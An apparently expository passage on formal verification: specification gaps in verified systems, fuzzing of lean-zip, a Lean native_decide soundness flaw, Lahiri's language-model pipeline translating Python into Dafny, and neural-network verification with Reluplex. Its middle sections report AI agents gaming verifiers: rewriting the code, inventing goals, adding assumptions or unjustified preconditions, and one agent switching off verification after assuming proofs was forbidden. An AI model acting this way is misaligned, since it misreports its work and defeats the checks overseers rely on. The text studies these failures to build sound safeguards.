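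Experienced teams write weak specifications too. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. One of them, IronFleet, detects duplicate requests so that it carries out each request only once. Duplicates occur because networks sometimes deliver a packet twice and clients resend requests that may have been lost. If IronFleet didn't detect them, a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2.

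Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines of code, and IronFleet still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the combined specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. In their view, linearizability, the property they set out to prove, does not include protection against duplicates, and the application can provide that protection itself. They added a comment to the source code to say so.

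Breaking a program on purpose is a good general test of a specification. The copying functions are a manual version of this test. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code and checks whether the proof still succeeds. The tool took on average between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to rediscover their change to IronFleet.

### The fuzzing study

Fuzzing means running a program on a huge number of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. The April post describes a weekend spent fuzzing lean-zip with a Claude agent. The post's author first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. They also removed lean-zip's optional links to the C version of zlib, leaving only the Lean code.

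Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They tested compression, two kinds of decompression, and the unpacking of ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives. Claude also compiled versions of the program that stop at the first memory error, ran tools that look for suspicious code, and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. The fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs and found four inputs that crashed the program, which revealed two bugs.

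The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as allocating memory. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime asked for 24 + n bytes, the extra 24 being for a header. The sum was a 64-bit number, so for the largest possible n it wrapped around:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes, and the function that had requested the array then read up to n bytes from a file into it. Any bytes beyond the reserved space overwrote other memory, which attackers can often exploit. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow if its header gave the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1. The bug was the same mistake as in Java's binary search, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

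The other bug was in lean-zip's code for unpacking ZIP archives. This code read the stated size from the header and requested that much memory from the runtime without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program makes this check and rejects such a file. No theorems covered lean-zip's archive code, so the missing check violated no specification.

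The same unchecked number triggered both bugs. Comparing it with the file size would have protected lean-zip from both, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime's overflow. Lean 4.28.1, released on 14 April, fixed the overflow (Lean, 2026). The faulty read now ends in an out-of-memory error, and similar overflows elsewhere in memory allocation should cause a crash instead of silently corrupting memory.

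The fuzzers found no memory errors outside the runtime. The C library, zlib, still has them. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists a recent security fix for a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. The April post calls the clean result for lean-zip the remarkable finding.

The fuzzing result is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory errors, and the round-trip theorem covers neither. Lean's design prevents most memory errors in any program, with or without theorems, and the unverified archive code had none either. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the lack of memory errors to Lean's type system. A fuzzing study that tested the theorem itself would compress each input, decompress it and compare the result with the original.

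### Whether the bugs count against the proof

Many readers complained that the post described no flaw in the proof, although its title had led them to expect one. They argued that a fault in Java's runtime is not a fault in every Java program, and that nobody should expect a proof to cover code that has no theorems about it. Once Lean's developers repair the runtime and somebody fixes the archive code, the existing proof will still be valid without changes.

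The author agreed about where the bugs were and said so in the post's conclusion. But the author answered that people run the whole binary, and that someone who loses their bitcoins to a buffer overflow will not be consoled to learn that it was in the language runtime, especially if the makers advertised the program as free of bugs.

The readers are right that neither bug is a counterexample to the theorem, but they are less convincing about the publicity. De Moura promises in his article that one proof covers "every possible input, every edge case", yet the 156-byte ZIP file is an input that crashed the program. His claim is true of inputs to the functions a theorem covers, but the main theorem covers only two functions, and neither opens an archive. Someone who hears only that lean-zip is verified can't know this. The seL4 project publishes a list of its assumptions, which gives its users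 much more information about what its proof covers.

The post compares lean-zip with CompCert, the verified C compiler. In 2011, researchers tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. According to Fonseca and colleagues, 11 of these were in CompCert. The post adds that none were in CompCert's verified optimisation passes.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues had found much the same distribution in IronFleet and the two other systems they studied, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months searching for bugs, especially in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the proofs were mainly about them.

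| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 | none |
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar relied on a network that never loses or duplicates packets, but sent its updates over one that can do both |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed duplicate execution |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the solver had crashed |

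Eight of the 11 bugs in the connecting code were in Verdi and three were in Chapar. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none of these bugs. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang. One of Verdi's bugs could lose data. Verdi saved a snapshot of its state after every 1,000 events, but it truncated the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between destroyed both. Chapar's developers defended their system much as lean-zip's defenders do, saying that its guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes.

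Another of Verdi's crashes started in proved code. When a server falls behind, the leader runs a function to list the log entries that the server has missed. The function calls itself once for each entry, and each call uses some of a limited area of memory called the stack. If a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack overflowed and the leader crashed. In the logic, the function always returns the right list because the logic has no stack limit. Fonseca and colleagues count this bug with those in the connecting code because the limit came from the runtime, but it shows that a program can fail while running a function whose proof is valid.

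For comparison, they reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the verified systems were research prototypes, while the others had far more features and users. Even so, eight months without a protocol bug is good evidence that the proofs worked where the developers applied them.

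The tool bugs are more alarming, because they could make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. IronFleet's build tool ran the verifier Dafny on each file and read its output. If the solver crashed, Dafny still printed a summary that didn't count the crash as an error, then a message that the solver had crashed. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it would accept and compile any program, including one that asserted `false`. This happened in practice because the IronFleet download paired a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, which kept the solver from starting.

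Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the verifier with programs it should reject. Their test kit, which combined such checks with simulated network and disk faults, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A contradiction from compiled code

De Moura writes that Lean keeps code and proofs in one system "with no translation gap". This is true of the step from program text to logic, but running a Lean program requires another translation. A compiler turns the program into C, and Lean replaces the logical definitions of some built-in functions with faster hand-written code. The theorems are about the logical definitions, but people run the compiled code, so the translation is not faithful if the two differ.

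In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported such a difference in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It involves a built-in function that extracts part of a string. When the function is called to extract one byte at an extremely large position, its logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

This bug affects proofs as well as programs because Lean has an optional command, `native_decide`, that uses compiled code in proofs. The command compiles a statement that a program can check, runs the compiled code, and, if the result is true, adds the statement to the proof as an axiom. The kernel, the small checker at the centre of Lean, accepts the axiom without repeating the calculation. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that the slice was empty and `native_decide` to prove that the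 same slice contained text. Together these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from this contradiction, and Trail of Bits used it to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

Every step follows from the axioms the kernel was given, so the kernel made no mistake, but one of those axioms was false. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report, and made the compiled function agree with its definition five days after it. The flaw affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the repair is in the first release candidate of 4.34.0.

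When cmlsharp, Wieser and colleagues (2025) discussed a similar flaw on Lean's forum the previous December, Wieser remarked that `native_decide` was well known to have soundness bugs. The command weakens one defence of lean-zip's proof, that a runtime bug cannot affect a theorem because the kernel is separate. If a theorem uses `native_decide`, its trusted base includes the compiler and the runtime.

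Several people have written independent versions of the kernel, in languages including Rust and Lean itself, that recheck a finished proof step by step. These versions guard against errors in the official kernel, but this fault was elsewhere. An independent kernel does not run the compiled string function, so it could not have detected the function's error. It could have exposed the extra axiom, and a checker that permits only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's `#print axioms` command also lists a theorem's axioms, and for the false proof of Fermat's theorem it listed a fourth, naming `native_decide`. Trail of Bits recommends following Lean's guidance for validating other people's proofs and calls for more work on alternative kernels.

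None of these checks covers a compiled program such as lean-zip. If a built-in function that lean-zip calls had a mismatch like the one in string slicing, the binary could return the wrong data even though the round-trip theorem was true and every kernel accepted its proof. For seL4, Sewell and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing the binary with the logic. De Moura describes no such comparison for lean-zip, so the evidence that the compiled program computes what the theorem describes comes from running it.

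## A language model translating Python for a proof checker

Lean-zip needed no translation into logic because Claude wrote it in Lean. Most developers use languages such as Python, in which nobody can state a theorem about a program, so their code has to be translated first. Rule-based translators such as seL4's C parser and Aeneas are slow to build, and each handles one language. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Microsoft Research, August 2026), Lahiri experimented with using a language model instead. The model restates a Python program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and then searches for a proof, which Dafny checks with the help of a solver. Nothing establishes that the translation is faithful, so Lahiri measured how often the final verdict was right.

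### 206 small programs

The programs come from HumanEval, a public collection of short Python exercises from 2021. Each exercise has a reference solution and a docstring, a brief English description of what the function should do. In an earlier project, GPT-4 had turned the docstrings into assertions that the function's result must satisfy. Lahiri paired each reference solution with a buggy variant, a different solution that violates the exercise's assertion on at least one test input.

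He started with 155 pairs. He dropped six because the reference solution violated its own assertion in further tests, 33 because the tests did not finish, and 13 because the assertion specified only the type of the result. That left 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones. Their median length is seven lines, and just over half contain a loop.

"Correct" has a narrow meaning here because many of the assertions are weak. The assertion for `encrypt` requires only that the output be as long as the input, so a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it.

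### What the model may see, and when

The model first uses the documentation of the Python library functions that the program calls to define them in Dafny, and derives a precondition from the docstring. It then translates the body of the program. Finally, it translates the assertion and looks for a proof.

The model must not see the assertion in the early stages, because it could then choose a library definition or a precondition that makes the assertion easy to prove. While it translates the body, its only feedback comes from Dafny's syntax and type checks, which are enough for it to produce a well-formed program but don't help it repair a bug.

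Each line of the translation has a tag that either quotes the Python line it came from or marks it as having no Python counterpart. The pipeline rejects untagged lines because they could contain altered logic. Once the proof search begins, the model may add invariants and lemmas but may not change the translated program, library definitions, precondition or goal, and software checks this after every round. The pipeline also rejects unproved assumptions and contradictory preconditions, which would make any goal provable. The model gets ten rounds to repair a failed proof and up to five fresh starts.

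### One program in both languages

Lahiri's running example adds 1 to each number in a list and takes the average. With slightly changed names, the Python is:

```
def shifted_mean(xs):
  "Average the list after adding 1 to each element; xs must be non-empty."
  return sum(x + 1 for x in xs) / len(xs)

# the result must equal sum(xs) / len(xs) + 1
```

The Dafny version puts the library model, the precondition, the program and the proof in one file. `|xs|` is the length of the list, and `real` is the type of exact real numbers.

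```
// library model: what Python's sum computes
function Sum(xs: seq<real>): real {
  if |xs| == 0 then 0.0 else xs[0] + Sum(xs[1..])
}

// translation of "x + 1 for x in xs"
function Shift(xs: seq<real>): seq<real> {
  seq(|xs|, i requires 0 <= i < |xs| => xs[i] + 1.0)
}

method ShiftedMean(xs: seq<real>) returns (r: real)
  requires |xs| > 0                            // precondition
  ensures r == Sum(xs) / (|xs| as real) + 1.0  // specification
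{
  r := Sum(Shift(xs)) / (|xs| as real);        // program
  ShiftedSum(xs);                              // proof step
  DivDistrib(Sum(xs), |xs| as real);           // proof step
}
```

The two proof steps call lemmas that the model found during the search. `ShiftedSum` states that

Sum(Shift(xs)) = Sum(xs) + |xs|

and its proof is by induction. For an empty list both sides are 0. Otherwise the first element contributes xs[0] + 1 to each side, and the rest of the list is a shorter case of the same claim. `DivDistrib` states that (a + n) / n = a / n + 1 whenever n is not 0. Putting Sum(xs) for a and |xs| for n gives the specification, and the precondition guarantees that n is not 0. Dafny breaks the file into seven proof obligations and proves them all.

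A person can compare `Sum` with Python's documentation, which describes `sum` as adding up the items, starting from 0, and returning 0 for an empty list. The precondition comes from the word "non-empty" in the docstring.

Lahiri restricts the list to exact fractions because the specification is false for Python's ordinary floating-point numbers. For the list [10¹⁶, −10¹⁶], for example, the function returns 0, but the assertion requires 1. Floating-point numbers of that size are two apart, so adding 1 to either element leaves it unchanged.

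### Proving that a program is wrong

If Dafny fails to prove a specification, the program may have a bug or the model may have missed a lemma. A separate refutation step therefore tries to prove the program wrong. The pipeline keeps the frozen translation and negates the specification mechanically. The model sees only the Python source and proposes an input on which the program fails. The pipeline adds that input as a further precondition, and the model must then prove the negated specification.

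Suppose the programmer had written `(sum(xs) + 1) / len(xs)`, adding 1 to the total instead of to each element. The result is too small by 1 − 1/n for a list of length n, so a test with one element would miss the bug. For [0, 0], the program returns 1/2 but the specification requires 1, and Dafny can confirm this. Finally, the pipeline replaces the negated specification with `false` and checks that the proof fails. If the proof succeeded, the proposed input would contradict the precondition, so the refutation would not show a bug in the program.

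### Results

Lahiri used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when he wrote the paper, for the main runs. CBMC, in the second half of the table, is a bounded model checker for C, so the language model translated the Python into C for it. CBMC searches for a run that breaks the assertion, but it follows loops and recursion only to a fixed depth, so a search that found nothing counted as no verdict.

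| Method | Correct programs accepted | Buggy programs accepted | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, proofs | 72 | 5 | n/a | n/a | 94% |
| Dafny, refutations | n/a | n/a | 47 | 6 | 89% |
| CBMC | n/a | n/a | 65 | 7 | 90% |
| Language model judging alone | 47 | 2 | 101 | 56 | 72% |
| Agent without stages | 98% | 98% | n/a | n/a | 50% |

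The combined run tries to refute each program, then tries to prove those it couldn't refute. In this run, the Dafny pipeline gave 128 verdicts, of which 118 were right (92 percent of the verdicts and 57 percent of all 206 programs). The separate totals for proofs and refutations add up to 130, so two programs must have received both. That can't happen with a single consistent formal model, so the language model presumably translated those programs differently on different attempts.

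The model's success depended heavily on which library functions a program used. It proved 22 of the 26 correct programs that pass one function to another, such as a condition to `filter`, because Dafny has close equivalents. It proved only 3 of the 9 that import modules or use built-in functions outside the simpler groups. Within the group that works with collections, it proved 4 of the 10 programs that manipulate strings and 11 of the other 15.

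The model judging alone read the program, the assertion and the docstring's assumptions about inputs, and had to answer every time. It was heavily biased towards rejection, but when it accepted a program it was right 47 times out of 49, a slightly better rate than the Dafny proofs, though on fewer programs. Its 72 percent is not directly comparable with the pipeline's 92 percent, because the pipeline could decline to answer. A judge that could also abstain would have been a harder baseline to beat. Even then, Dafny would have the advantage that each verdict comes with a file people can inspect, while the judge gives only an opinion.

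Weaker models did much worse under the same checks. GPT-5 mini proved 56 correct programs and 38 buggy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved 41 correct programs and 12 buggy ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved only 11 correct programs and 2 buggy ones, since most of its translations failed the type checker or the pipeline's own checks. GPT-5 mini's 38 proofs of buggy programs show that the stages can't keep out false proofs unless the model also translates well.

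### The agent that proved almost everything

The last row of the table shows what happened when Lahiri gave an agent the same task without stages. The agent had to write a Dafny method with the specification and keep repairing it until Dafny accepted the result. Half the programs in the set were buggy, and the agent "proved" 98 percent of the correct ones and 98 percent of the buggy ones, so its verdict gave no information about whether a program was correct.

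Dafny correctly accepted all of these proofs, but they were about other programs or other specifications. In 57 percent of the false proofs, the agent had rewritten the code. In 35 percent it had restated the goal using library helpers it had invented, and in 8 percent it had added an explicit assumption. Of the same false proofs, 56 percent also contained a precondition that nothing in the task justified.

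For the buggy version of `shifted_mean`, the four manoeuvres could look like this:

| Change | What the agent would write | Why Dafny accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the code | Compute `Sum(Shift(xs))` instead of `Sum(xs) + 1.0` | The bug is gone from the Dafny version |
| Restate the goal | Define `ShiftedAverage` with the buggy formula and require the result to equal it | The program now defines its own right answer |
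| Add an assumption | `assume` that the result equals the required value | Dafny takes assumptions as given |
| Add a precondition | Require the list to have exactly one element | The buggy program is right for such lists |

Other projects have seen the same behaviour. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a coding agent for Ada/SPARK, a language for high-assurance software, that assumed a proof obligation instead of proving it. After a human reviewer noticed and the team forbade this, the agent switched off verification for many parts of the code. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports that an earlier tool, meant only to annotate C programs, changed the source code of two of them, which invalidated the results. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) guards against weakened postconditions, strengthened preconditions and unproved assumptions, because training that rewards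 a model for passing the verifier also rewards these shortcuts.

Listing every such loophole in advance is hard. Lwin (2026) reports in *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* that an audit of his own tool found a way to insert the hypothesis `False` into a Lean file. Lean correctly checked a theorem of the form "if false, then the program is correct", and the tool reported that the program was correct. Lwin concludes that a tool must compare the theorem that was proved, with all its hypotheses, to the one the user asked for.

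### Eleven wrong verdicts

The staged pipeline gave 11 wrong verdicts across its separate proof and refutation runs. Lahiri traced each one to its cause.

| Function | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| `string_xor` | Correct program refuted | Nothing required the two strings to have equal length |
| `find_closest_elements` | Correct program refuted | Nothing excluded NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number" |
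| `modp` | Correct program refuted | Nothing required the modulus p to be positive |
| `vowels_count` | Correct program refuted | Nothing excluded letters outside the basic English set |
| `decimal_to_binary` | Correct program refuted | Nothing excluded negative numbers |
| `histogram` | Correct program refuted | Nothing required each item to be a single letter |
| `parse_nested_parens` | Buggy program proved | The precondition ruled out empty strings and stray spaces |
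| `sum_squares` | Buggy program proved | The Dafny version accepted only integers |
| `double_the_difference` | Buggy program proved | The Dafny version accepted only integers |
| `max_element` | Buggy program proved | The library model contained the program's bug |
| `sort_array` | "Buggy" program proved | The benchmark's label was wrong |

All six wrong refutations are real violations of the assertion in Python. The docstring for `modp` asks for 2ⁿ modulo p, and the assertion requires 0 ≤ result < p, which no number can satisfy when p = −1. A programmer would assume that p is positive, but neither the docstring nor the assertion includes that condition. `decimal_to_binary` should return only zeros and ones between two copies of "db". Python writes −3 in binary as "-0b11", so when the function removes the first two characters, a "b" is left in the answer.

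Three of the wrong proofs have the opposite fault, a precondition that is too strong. The buggy version of `parse_nested_parens` fails on the empty string and on strings with leading, trailing or doubled spaces. The model used the docstring to derive a precondition that excluded exactly those inputs, although it was not given the assertion. Such a precondition makes the formal model an under-approximation, whereas one that is too weak makes it an over-approximation.

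`max_element` should return the largest number in a list, but the buggy version returns that number plus 1. The assertion compares the result with Python's built-in `max`. To model `max`, the language model copied the loop from the buggy program, including the added 1. The program and the definition of `max` therefore agree (both return 6 for the list [3, 5]), and Dafny proves the specification. Hiding the assertion could not prevent this, because the language model still had access to the program while it wrote the library definitions. Writing them from the documentation alone would have avoided the error, and running the definition on a few lists and comparing the results with Python's would have revealed it. Lahiri proposes such tests as part of his general method but left them out of this experiment.

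The pipeline was right about `sort_array`. The docstring specifies non-negative integers, and the supposedly buggy program fails only on negative ones. Someone had added a test with a negative number to the benchmark, which violated the docstring.

### Whether a rule-based translator would do better

None of the 11 wrong verdicts came from a mistranslated statement in a program's body. A perfect rule-based translator of Python would therefore have fixed few of them, since preconditions and library models come from English documentation. Lahiri's comparison with Nagini, a verifier that translates Python by fixed rules, also suggests this. Nagini proved none of the unmodified programs and immediately rejected 83 percent of them because they lacked type annotations. When an agent supplied the annotations, 98 percent of the programs reached the verifier, but Nagini still proved only 2 percent.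 Nagini's users normally write the preconditions, library contracts and loop invariants, which nobody had supplied here.

Lahiri says this is not a judgement of Nagini's ability. It also does not show how much the language model's translation contributed. A better test would combine a rule-based translator for the program's body with an agent that writes everything else.

Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil (2026) built PastaLean, a translator that could be used in such a test. It converts Python into Lean by fixed rules and covers more than 92 percent of the solutions in an extended version of HumanEval. They argue that a language model may turn incorrect Python into correct Lean, as the unstaged agent did in Dafny, whereas a fixed translator is highly unlikely to repair a bug by accident. A program translated by fixed rules can still behave differently from the original. In Python, if `a` is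 a list, then after `b = a` both names refer to that list, so appending a number to `b` also changes `a`. PastaLean's default translation treats them as separate lists, and users who want Python's behaviour must choose a mode that is slower to verify. The version for proofs also replaces floating-point numbers with real numbers. But these departures are the same for every program, so people can document and watch for them.

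Lwin's tool also uses fixed rules to translate Python into both Dafny and Lean, and it rejects constructs it doesn't support. Nobody has proved the translators correct, and an error in the part they share would affect both. The proofs can also be laborious. A 37-line time parser from Python's standard library needed 976 lines of supporting Lean.

Another option is to check each translation after it is made, as Sewell and colleagues did for seL4's compiled code. *IRONPROOF* (2026) used a solver to compare programs in the old business language COBOL with their Python translations, and found concrete errors in 38 translations by language models. Its proofs start from a parsed version of the COBOL, so they can't reveal a mistake in the parsing.

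### What a verdict that is right 92 percent of the time supports

Lahiri argues that nobody could prove his method sound even in principle, because some of the assumptions about libraries and inputs exist only in English. He proposes to measure its accuracy on programs whose status is known and improve it with data, like any learned component. Some earlier tools for finding defects in C code also gave up soundness. They deliberately used optimistic models of the program, and were useful because engineers could confirm the bugs. Even seL4's much more careful translation was slightly unfaithful. Lahiri aims for 99.99 percent accuracy, with a checkable artifact for each verdict.

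The measured 92 percent is an average over a set in which half the programs are buggy. Suppose instead that only one program in ten is buggy, with 927 correct programs and 103 buggy ones, and that the pipeline's error rates stay the same. The pipeline would produce 648 right proofs and five wrong ones, so more than 99 percent of its proofs would be right. It would also produce 47 right refutations and 54 wrong ones, so more than half of its refutations would be false alarms.

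False alarms are easier to handle because a refutation includes a specific input. The user can run the program on it and decide whether such an input could occur. With a wrong proof, the user has no such input to check and has to read the precondition, the argument types and the library definitions. This takes a minute for `shifted_mean` but would be a substantial review for a program with many dependencies. Lahiri also wants the system to explain each proof in terms of the original Python, but he has not yet built that part.

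If the user finds these parts acceptable and the program's body faithfully translated, the proof covers every input that the precondition allows. The user still can't conclude that the program does what the docstring describes, because the assertion may be as weak as the one for `encrypt`. The pipeline gave no verdict for 78 of the 206 programs, and the user learns very little about those.

The 92 percent also may not hold for other software. The programs are tiny, and the model has probably seen HumanEval during training. With only 128 verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 86 to 96 percent because of chance alone. Demonstrating 99.99 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level would take at least about 30,000 verdicts without an error. The labels would have to be at least as reliable, and one of the 206 in this set was wrong.

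### Checking specifications that AI systems write

Lahiri's experiment took the assertions as given, but a developer would often want the model to write those too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates why this is difficult, using a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Only the user knows whether the result should be [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that appeared twice.

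Tests can still reveal many bad specifications. A specification is too strict if it rejects a correct output and too loose if it accepts a wrong one. For example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays, which experts labelled as strong. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade repetitions. An automated check that altered the expected outputs showed that the specification was too loose, because an empty result always satisfied it. Requiring every common element to occur in the result fixed the problem.

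In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is. They had language models write specifications and proofs for 762 tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and examined the ones Verus accepted. Only 42.3 percent of these passed three further checks: a search for trivial specifications, a set of concrete inputs and outputs, and a comparison with a reference specification. One accepted specification was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection, so for {[1, 2], [3]} it allowed [9].

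Some of the specifications outside the 42.3 percent may be correct. The comparison with the reference flags a specification when Verus fails to prove the two equivalent, which can happen even when they are. Wang and colleagues also picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them to be probably defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

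Difficulty in proving things distorts other measurements too. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems on concrete cases in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 percent. But a specification counted as successful only if a model could also prove that it accepted every correct test case, and Gemini could do this for only 50 of the 164 specifications written by experts. The low score therefore reflects difficulty with proving as much as difficulty with specifying. In Dafny, where a solver does more of the proving, *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that two models together annotated 98.2 percent of 110 programs well enough to verify them,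 and that test cases exposed every defective specification.

In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) use a stricter test. An agent must prove, from the specification alone, that a small example gives the expected result. For sorting, it must prove that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. If the specification is too loose, no such proof exists. They applied this test to textbook algorithms that agents had already implemented and verified, and found gaps in the specifications of eight. One specification, for inserting an item into a hash table, allowed the operation to report failure every time, even when the table was empty. The other 44 passed, though Swamy and Lahiri warn that small examples can miss gaps, and that an agent that writes both the specification and the tests might fit one to the other.

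All these methods need someone who knows the right output for particular inputs. *Intent Formalization* also describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84 percent of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40 percent without it.

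## The ACAS Xu networks written out as logic

Translating the statements in a program's body caused little trouble in Lahiri's experiment, and translating a simple neural network's computation is even easier. The network is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and applications of one simple function, with no library calls, loops or pointers, so it can be written as a formula almost directly.

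The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks, and verifier developers have used them as a benchmark ever since.

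Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible pieces of previous advice and nine values for the time.

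### A neuron as two cases

A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then applies an activation function to z. The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In logic, the output y = ReLU(z) becomes

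(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z < 0 and y = 0)

If-statements get the same treatment. The weights and biases are constants after training, so each case contains only linear equations and inequalities. Joining the formulas for all the neurons with "and" gives a formula for the whole network. This formula describes an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas real hardware rounds them.

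A formula of this kind can be exact and still be hard to interpret. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives two networks with the same three hidden neurons but different weights. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which simplifies to the larger of x₁ and x₂. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. It seems to approximate the maximum too, but this is not apparent from its formula.

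### Two neurons, four combinations

The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

is a network with two hidden neurons. Suppose that x lies between −2 and 3 and the claim is that f(x) never exceeds 1. A solver looks for a counterexample, an x with f(x) > 1. Each neuron has two cases, so there are four combinations to try:

| Case for ReLU(x) | Case for ReLU(x − 1) | Possible x | f(x) | Can f(x) exceed 1? |
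|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0, output x | x ≥ 1, output x − 1 | 1 to 3 | x − (x − 1) = 1 | No |
| x ≥ 0, output x | x < 1, output 0 | 0 to just below 1 | x | No |
| x < 0, output 0 | x ≥ 1, output x − 1 | None, the cases contradict each other | n/a | No |
| x < 0, output 0 | x < 1, output 0 | −2 to just below 0 | 0 | No |

No combination allows a counterexample, so the claim is proved.

Tracking only the range of each value takes less computation. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 3, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 2, so their difference lies between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. A difference of 3 would require x to be 3 for one neuron and at most 1 for the other. Ranges don't record that both terms depend on the same x, which is also why `x - x` looked as if it could be 7.

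Bounding each neuron with straight lines works better. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins its two end points, and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. For the example, ReLU(x) is at most 0.6x + 1.2, so

f(x) ≤ 0.6x + 1.2 − α(x − 1)

With α = 0.6, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.8, which is much better than 3 but still not enough. Splitting the second neuron into its two cases finishes the proof. If x ≥ 1, the first neuron's input must also be positive, so f(x) = 1. If x < 1, the second neuron's output is 0 and the first neuron's is at most 1. The first neuron never needs a split, so the proof needs two cases instead of four.

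A saving like this matters far more for ACAS Xu. One of its networks has 300 hidden neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the combinations

Without the ReLUs, the formula would be a list of linear constraints, which the simplex method has solved efficiently for decades. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value is outside its permitted range, the method moves it back and adjusts other variables so the equations still hold. It stops when every value is in range or when it reaches a variable that no adjustment can bring into range.

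Reluplex extends the simplex method to ReLUs by giving each neuron one variable for its input and another for its output. The two values may temporarily violate the ReLU equation, just as simplex lets variables temporarily go out of range. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They search for an x between 0 and 1 that makes the result at least 0.5.

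All the values start at 0, so the result is too small. Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The outputs of the two neurons must now add up to 0.5, so Reluplex sets the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, which violates the ReLU. Reluplex repairs this by raising the input to 0.5, which also raises x to 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as the ReLU requires. Every constraint now holds, and Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting any neuron into cases.

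If a neuron needs repair five times, Reluplex splits it. Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, and a neuron whose input range no longer includes 0 doesn't need to be split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 percent of the neurons settled all the others. When a branch is contradictory, Reluplex identifies which split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

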